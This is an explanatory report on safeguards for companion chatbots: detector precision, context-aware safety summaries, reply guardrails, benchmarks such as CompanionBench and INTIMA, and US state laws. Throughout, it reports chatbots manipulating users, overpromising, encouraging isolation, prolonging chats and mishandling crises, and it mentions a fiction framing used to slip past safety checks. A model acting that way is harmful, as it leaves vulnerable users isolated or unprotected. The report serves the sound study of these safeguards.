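The behaviors were also much more common in the test sets than they are in practice, with one positive example for every four negatives. This ratio let the team compare detectors fairly, but it also raised precision. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the figures do not apply to real conversations.

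The detector for exclusivity, such as calling the chatbot irreplaceable, shows how large the difference can be. Its best version had a recall of 0.917 and a precision of 1.000, but only 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the full set of chats showed exclusivity. The table shows what the precision would be, at the same recall, if the detector wrongly flagged a small share of the other messages.

| Share of other messages wrongly flagged | Precision with one positive in five | Precision with 16 positives in 12,726 |
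|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 54% |
| 1% | 96% | 10% |
| 5% | 82% | 2% |

The test can't rule out the middle row. The reported recall matches finding 11 of 12 examples, which implies about 48 negatives in each of the five test sets, or 240 in all. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of such messages would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 240. But the rate of false alarms could be lower in practice, because half of the negatives showed some other overreliance behavior, which made them harder to classify than most real messages.

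Missing one exclusive remark is also much less serious than missing a suicide plan. If it is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the system should intervene only when the chance of being right is above 17%. If only 10% of a detector's flags are correct, the system should not intervene on every flag. Emotional overreliance therefore needs a different threshold from suicidal danger, even if both thresholds use true probabilities and apply to every kind of talk.

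Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than single ones. Suppose one user in 1,000 overrelies on a chatbot, and a weekly check flags 90% of these users and 1% of everyone else. After one flagged week, the chance that the user overrelies is about 8%. After two, it is 89% if mistakes in different weeks are unrelated. Often they are related, because a program that misclassifies a user's sarcasm one week will probably do so again the next. Waiting for a pattern still has some benefit in that case.

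Patterns matter in crises too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards could fall short. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar weakness after having a language model play users who became more emotional and evasive as a conversation went on. The chatbots stayed polite, but they became more likely to fail to balance empathy with responsibility as the emotion rose. Some replies lectured the user, and others were so sympathetic that they excused harmful behavior.

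OpenAI's newer approach relies more on context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation without "overreacting in ordinary conversations". For rare, serious cases, a separate model also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time. If a user talks on Monday about wanting to die and asks on Tuesday about medicines, the note could change how ChatGPT answers.

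In OpenAI's tests of difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% for suicide or self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The company also reported that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

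The new approach addresses part of the complaint about the router, because a message such as "That's amazing, Nexus" looks harmless when read alongside an hour of cheerful conversation. But OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear from the announcement how often affectionate users still get a cautious reply. An average across ordinary chats could also hide a worse experience for the small share of people who use ChatGPT as a companion. The approach covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not respond to the nightly message about the only good part of the day. The announcement does not mention the router, so it is also unclear whether paying users still have both systems.

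A company can judge whole conversations and still use one threshold, by giving each conversation a single score. Patterns across messages are therefore a reason to score more than one message at a time and to treat overreliance separately from suicidal danger, but they do not by themselves justify different thresholds for affection, roleplay and commands.

### The case for keeping one threshold

Someone may die if a system misses a sign that they are in danger, whereas most false alarms are only briefly irritating. Current systems do miss such signs. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report which found that OpenAI's alerts for parents had not worked as intended. A parent in that position would gladly have accepted many unnecessary warnings. If companies make their systems less sensitive in order to please affectionate users, they will sometimes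 fail someone who needed help.

Suppose the company in the invented example raises the threshold for affectionate messages, which halves false alarms on those messages but cuts the share of dangers caught from 90% to 60%. It would avoid about 3,900 false alarms but miss about 58 more dangers, or one for every 67 false alarms avoided. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the change does more harm than good.

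Sorting messages by kind also introduces new mistakes. If the sorting program mislabelled 5% of the distressed messages as affectionate, the system would apply the higher threshold to them and miss about 15 more dangers. The company would avoid only a little over 50 false alarms for each additional miss. Even a 5% error rate is optimistic, because in the ChatGPT study described earlier, the program that labelled how people related to the chatbot was right only 72% of the time.

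Mistakes would be most serious in roleplay, where a character's suicidal thoughts may be the user's own. A higher threshold for stories would make users in this situation harder to notice. It would also create a loophole, because anyone could try to avoid the safety system by starting a request with "In my novel". A lower threshold for distress doesn't create this loophole, because it only adds interventions.

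A single threshold is also easier to check. A regulator can ask a company what its threshold is, test it with sample messages and see whether it has changed since last year. If each kind of talk had its own threshold, the regulator would also have to check how the company sorts messages, and the company could weaken its protection without changing any threshold by relabelling distress as roleplay.

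These are good reasons to be cautious about a more lenient threshold for affection or fiction, but weaker reasons to treat every intervention alike. Without sorting messages by kind, a company can show a crisis line even when danger is unlikely and save refusals and alerts for stronger evidence.

A company that uses one threshold should still measure its effects for each kind of talk. In the invented example, an auditor who saw only the overall precision of 9.6% would not learn that affectionate users get three quarters of the false alarms, or that most of the missed dangers are in distressed messages. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report would be most useful if it gave precision and estimated recall for each kind of talk, and the number of people each type of intervention affected.

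## Safeguards that vary with the kind and pattern of use

Companies can make a safety system better suited to companionship use without setting a more lenient threshold for affection or fiction. The system can judge whole conversations instead of single messages, and it can escalate its response from no action to a gentle question to crisis help. It can also use separate detectors for separate risks, which lets it treat suicidal danger as urgent and growing isolation as gradual.

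### Matching the response to the pattern

Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should act on patterns that recur or compound. A pattern recurs when, for example, someone asks a chatbot every night to judge who was right in a quarrel. It compounds when the same person also starts calling the chatbot the only one who understands them. The donated chats are weak evidence for acting on such patterns, since only twelve people showed any harm.

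The team also opposes adding the behaviors up into one "overreliance" score. Someone who lets a chatbot make decisions needs a different response from someone who fears losing it. The table lists their suggested responses, with invented examples.

| Recurring pattern | Suggested response | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the chatbot judge feelings or make decisions | Ask for the user's own view first, or offer several possibilities | "Before I answer, what do you think?" |
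| Treating the chatbot as irreplaceable or as a substitute for people | Encourage other sources of support | "Does your sister know about this?" |
| Distress about the relationship with the chatbot | Remind the user of its limits, and that its behavior, memory or personality may change | "An update could change how I talk to you." |

The first two responses are mild enough that a mistake would do little damage. The last seems riskier, because a woman who already fears that her companion has stopped caring may find no comfort in hearing that it could change overnight. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether any of these responses helps.

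Some patterns of use barely show in text, so the team suggests looking for compulsive use in records of when people use the app and in their own reports. A crisis response should never wait for a pattern to appear, because someone in immediate danger may have given no earlier sign.

### One user over four weeks

The table compares three safeguard designs using the example of Ruth, an invented user who talks to a companion called Theo most evenings. One design applies a single threshold for suicidal danger to each message, and another applies it to each conversation. The third uses separate detectors, tracks patterns from week to week and responds in steps.

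| Week | What Ruth writes | Each message | Each conversation | Separate detectors and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'd die without you, goodnight", after Theo finds a lost recipe | Shows a crisis line | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 2 | On four evenings, asks Theo whether she was wrong to be angry with her sister | Does nothing | Does nothing | Theo asks what she thinks before giving a view |
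| 3 | Keeps asking, says twice that only Theo understands her, and cancels dinner with her sister to stay in and talk | Does nothing | Does nothing | Theo asks how things are with her sister and whether she would like to see her another day |
| 4 | "I'm just a weight on everyone." An hour later: "Gave my sister the cat's papers and my spare keys. So tired. Goodnight, love." | Does nothing, because neither message scores high enough alone | Asks whether she is thinking about suicide and shows a crisis line | Does the same |

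The design that checks each message separately intervenes once in the month, on a night when it isn't needed, and misses the night when it is. Judging each conversation as a whole corrects both mistakes, but it does nothing in weeks 2 and 3 because it checks only for suicide risk and doesn't take earlier evenings into account. The last design responds in those weeks, when a question is only a small intrusion and Ruth can still rearrange a dinner.

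Real cases would be less clear. If Ruth's sister had bullied her for years, cancelling the dinner might have been a healthy decision, and Theo would be nudging her back towards someone who hurts her. Four evenings of questions could also mean a bad week. This is a reason for the early steps to be questions that Ruth can dismiss, and for Theo to listen to her answer. Even a good question becomes tiresome if Theo asks it every night.

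### Guardrails that check the chatbot's replies

A safety system can also monitor the chatbot instead of the user. If it detects a bad reply before the user sees it, the chatbot can write another, and a false alarm may cause only a short delay.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for companions and trained a guardrail on the failures it found. The test covers 13 categories of harm, including self-harm and hate speech as well as manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user. The team divided these into 135 "test points", each a specific thing a companion should not do. They created 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a matching companion and a situation that invites one of these failures. One language model played the user, and another judged the conversation.

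Across ten models, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one chatbot reply to 28.1% with seven. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because more replies give a chatbot more chances to fail. In the seven-reply conversations, roughly 5.6% first became unsafe at the second reply and another 5.6% at the third, but only about 2.2% did so at each of the last two. The result supports testing more than one reply, but it is weak evidence that companions become less safe as a conversation goes on.

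A low overall failure rate also did not guarantee safety in a relationship. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, averaging 3.8%, but failed 27% of the time on infidelity.

To train the guardrail, called CompanionGuard, the team located the first bad reply in each failed conversation. They used the conversation ending with that reply as an unsafe example, and the same conversation one reply shorter as a safe one. These pairs train the program to detect the point at which a conversation becomes unsafe.

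CompanionGuard's reported scores imply that, in a test on 857 new examples, it caught 74% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones (89 of 329). On the same task, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the unsafe examples but wrongly flagged 73% of the safe ones.

A false-alarm rate of 27% would be far too high for a system that interrupts the user, but the rate for ordinary chats may be quite different. Every safe example came from a conversation that was about to turn unsafe under pressure from a simulated user. CompanionGuard therefore never learned from a conversation that stayed safe to the end, and this test doesn't measure how it would classify a relaxed, affectionate one. On one collection of real companion conversations, its F1 score was 59%, compared with 77% on the team's own test.

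SHIELD, an earlier system, needs no training. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, gave a second language model written instructions to read each exchange and either let it pass or show the user a warning. It looks for five risks:

- emotional over-attachment
- violations of consent and boundaries
- roleplay of abuse, violence or crime
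- manipulation to keep the user talking
- encouragement to withdraw from other people

The team tested SHIELD with 100 prompts, ten of which were ordinary technical questions. Five models from 2025 produced 498 usable replies, and a researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of them inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these (59.4%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate replies (5.1%).

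That is a low false-alarm rate, but more than a third of the warnings were still mistaken, in a test where about one reply in eight was bad. The share of mistaken warnings would be higher where bad replies are rarer. Shorter instructions halved the unnecessary warnings but let more bad replies through. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, caught none of the bad replies, which suggests that a filter for openly dangerous content can miss emotional manipulation entirely.

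Ben-Zion and colleagues want SHIELD to catch unhealthy dynamics before they escalate. But each test conversation had only one round, so the results don't show whether it would detect a problem that develops over weeks, such as Ruth's.

### What counts as a good reply to affection

Most affectionate messages call for no intervention, only a good reply. Two tests of chatbots take different views of what that is.

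In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used language models to write 368 prompts based on companionship behaviors that ChatGPT users described on Reddit, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then used another model to check the replies for two kinds of trait. Companionship-reinforcing traits include excessive agreement, claims to human feelings, efforts to prolong the conversation and suggestions that the chatbot is better than people. Boundary-maintaining traits include stating that the chatbot is a program, refusing a human role, acknowledging professional limits and directing the user to other people. A reply can show both kinds, and a reply with neither counts as neutral.

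All four models, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, showed more reinforcing than boundary-maintaining traits. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as human when users wrote about love or friendship, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when they described problems such as loneliness or grief. Kaffee and colleagues worry that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable.

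That worry depends on the labels being right, and one is doubtful. INTIMA treats follow-up questions as a way of keeping the user talking. Some are, but listeners also ask them to find out whether a distressed person is safe.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scores ten skills, such as understanding emotions, staying with uncertainty and challenging a user's harsh view of themselves, and deducts points for 18 faults. An unprompted "as an AI" remark is one of the mildest faults, but an honest answer is not a fault if the user asks whether they are talking to an AI. The most serious group of faults includes mishandling a crisis and promising too much, as in "I'll always be here".

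The table applies both sets of criteria to invented replies. In the first three rows, the user writes, "Goodnight, love. You're the only one who gets me." In the last row, the user asks, "Are you an AI, or do you really love me?"

| Reply | INTIMA | CompanionBench |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll always be here, love. You don't need them." | Reinforces companionship | Heavy penalty for the promise |
| "As an AI, I have no feelings. Consider seeing a professional." | Maintains boundaries | Penalty for breaking character without cause |
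| "Goodnight. I'm glad you told me about the interview. Your sister might like to hear how it went." | Does some of both | Probably no penalty |
| "I'm an AI, so I don't love you as a person would. I'm glad these talks help." | Mostly maintains boundaries | No penalty, because the user asked |

The tests give the same result for the first reply but different results for the second, which sets a boundary but would probably feel like a rejection. CompanionBench handles this case better. A user who has shown no confusion about what the chatbot is does not need a correction with every goodnight, but anyone who asks what it is should get the truth, even in the middle of a romance.

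CompanionBench also measures how simulated users react. Each one has private thoughts in layers and reveals the deeper ones only if the chatbot earns it. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. In the warmest-sounding reply, the chatbot calls her fear normal and says the couple will be very happy. She closes up because she dreads being told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. A plainer reply that recognises her fear of losing her say over her own life gets her to explain.

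Across 28 models, the most common failing was offering warmth instead of substance. The models often gave empty encouragement, and among the most serious faults, overpromising was the most common. Three models built for roleplay ranked near the bottom.

There are reasons to be careful with CompanionBench too. Liu, Chai and colleagues had no human listeners for comparison, and a simulated user opening up is not evidence that a real user would benefit. Chatbots also score higher for drawing out deeper confessions, but Nguyen and colleagues list sharing one's private life among the behaviors that may point to overreliance. A chatbot could therefore score very well even if its users came to confide only in it.

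### Whether warmth itself is a risk

The evidence against warmth is mostly indirect. Validation and affection were associated with a shift towards AI in the month-long ChatGPT trial, and nearly all of Replika's harmful replies in one test were supportive.

But those replies were harmful because of what they supported, such as withdrawing from friends. The general-purpose assistants in the simulated crises also showed that a chatbot can listen warmly and still refer people to help.

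Warmth would therefore be a poor trigger for a safeguard, because almost every reply from a companion is warm. A more useful safeguard would check whether the reply also makes a promise the company may break, agrees with a false belief, or gives the user a reason to avoid other people. For example, "I'm glad you told me instead of them" is as warm as "I'm glad you told me", but only the first needs correcting, because it discourages the user from confiding in other people.

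A chatbot could be kind and sensible in every reply and still, over a year, draw someone away from their friends. Tests that score individual replies can't detect this. A company could investigate by randomly assigning consenting users to a warmer or plainer version for several months and comparing the two groups' social lives.

### What California and New York require

California and New York both have laws about companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) became law in October 2025. New York's rules took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces them.

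| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship | Those designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters |
| Main exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers | Customer service and internal business systems; systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help |
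| Telling users it is not human | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and at least every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing harmful content, which includes referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting and addressing signs of danger, which includes referring users to crisis services |
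| Enforcement | People who suffer an injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California gives companies additional duties when they know a user is a minor. They must tell the minor that they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

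Both laws focus on what a chatbot is and what it does in a crisis. Neither requires a company to look for overreliance or respond to patterns like the one in Ruth's second and third weeks. They do require a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so a company can't respond with only a gentle question. It can ask the question and show the referral beneath an otherwise normal reply.

From July 2027, California companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A high total could mean that a company's users are in distress, or that its system mistakes fiction, such as a vampire romance, for a real crisis. The number will be hard to interpret without estimates of how many referrals were warranted and how many dangers the system missed.

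One of the three criteria in New York's definition of an AI companion is that it asks unprompted questions about emotions. A company that wanted to stay outside the law would therefore have a reason to keep its chatbot from checking on a user's state of mind, although such questions can be the least intrusive safeguard available.

The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in general, bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. In the United States, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission and Congress have investigated companies' chatbot policies. An executive order from December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws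 Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law firm notes that the order does not override state law as an act of Congress could, but it makes the future of such laws less certain.

### Whether the laws reach general-purpose assistants

Laws that cover only companion apps will miss most companionship use, because far more American companion users talk to ChatGPT than to Character.AI.

California's definition seems to include ChatGPT. It depends on what a system can do, and ChatGPT can remember its users and clearly meets some people's social needs. The exclusion for productivity covers only bots used solely for such purposes. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns in its guide, *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, that the law may affect chatbots not designed purely for social interaction. Shi and colleagues call the definition "reasonably broad" but want it to unambiguously include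 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

New York's law is less clear because its coverage depends on what a system was designed to do. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* interprets the law as covering chatbots that act as companions, whatever their original purpose. But an assistant's maker could argue that it designed and marketed the product mainly for efficiency and research. That argument weakens as makers add memory and expressive voices and advertise their assistants as good company.

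A broad definition can also require reminders that are useless to the person receiving them. If New York's law covers ChatGPT, a programmer who spends the afternoon fixing code should be reminded every three hours that the chatbot is not human. California's law causes less of this problem because it requires timed reminders only for known minors. A rule that applied only during companionship use would spare the programmer, but the company would have to monitor what he says to tell which kind of use it is. Rules based on products are crude, but they don't require this monitoring.

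### Telling users that a task has become personal

Shi and colleagues propose requiring chatbots to tell users when they detect that a conversation has moved from help with a task to emotional support. They argue that people who drift into confiding during a task may not notice the shift, and that a brief notice would let them decide whether to continue. They also want companies to warn new users that talking to AI may change whom they turn to for support.

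The warning for new users is easy to add and doesn't intrude on anyone, though many people will click past it. The notice during a conversation is harder to justify. Suppose the husband who wanted ChatGPT's help with an apology has just admitted that he is ashamed of himself. A notice that the conversation now involves emotional support might prompt him to call a friend, or it might embarrass him into silence. Shi and colleagues offer no evidence about which is more likely.

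The notice would also often be wrong. If about 3% of conversations involve emotional support, as they estimate, a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of the others would send about as many mistaken notices as correct ones. Many conversations, such as a request for advice about a marriage, also have no clear point where the task ends and the support begins.

Users would also lose privacy, because the company would have to check everyone's conversations for emotion, including those of people who only wanted help with an email. Most large chatbot companies already scan for signs of danger, but a record of who is lonely, ashamed or unhappily married is valuable for other purposes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance, especially if companies keep these signals as lasting profiles or use them to increase engagement. They call for openness with users, user control,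 and as little data as possible.

The two teams' proposals also conflict over memory. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. But a system with no record of Ruth's second week can't detect a pattern that continues into her third. Separating the companion's memory from the safety record could meet both aims. Theo could discard the details of her quarrel while the safety system kept only a short-lived count, such as "asked for a judgment on four evenings", which Ruth could see and delete. Showing her that count at the end of the month would also give her the information Shi and colleagues want users to have, without interrupting her when she is upset.
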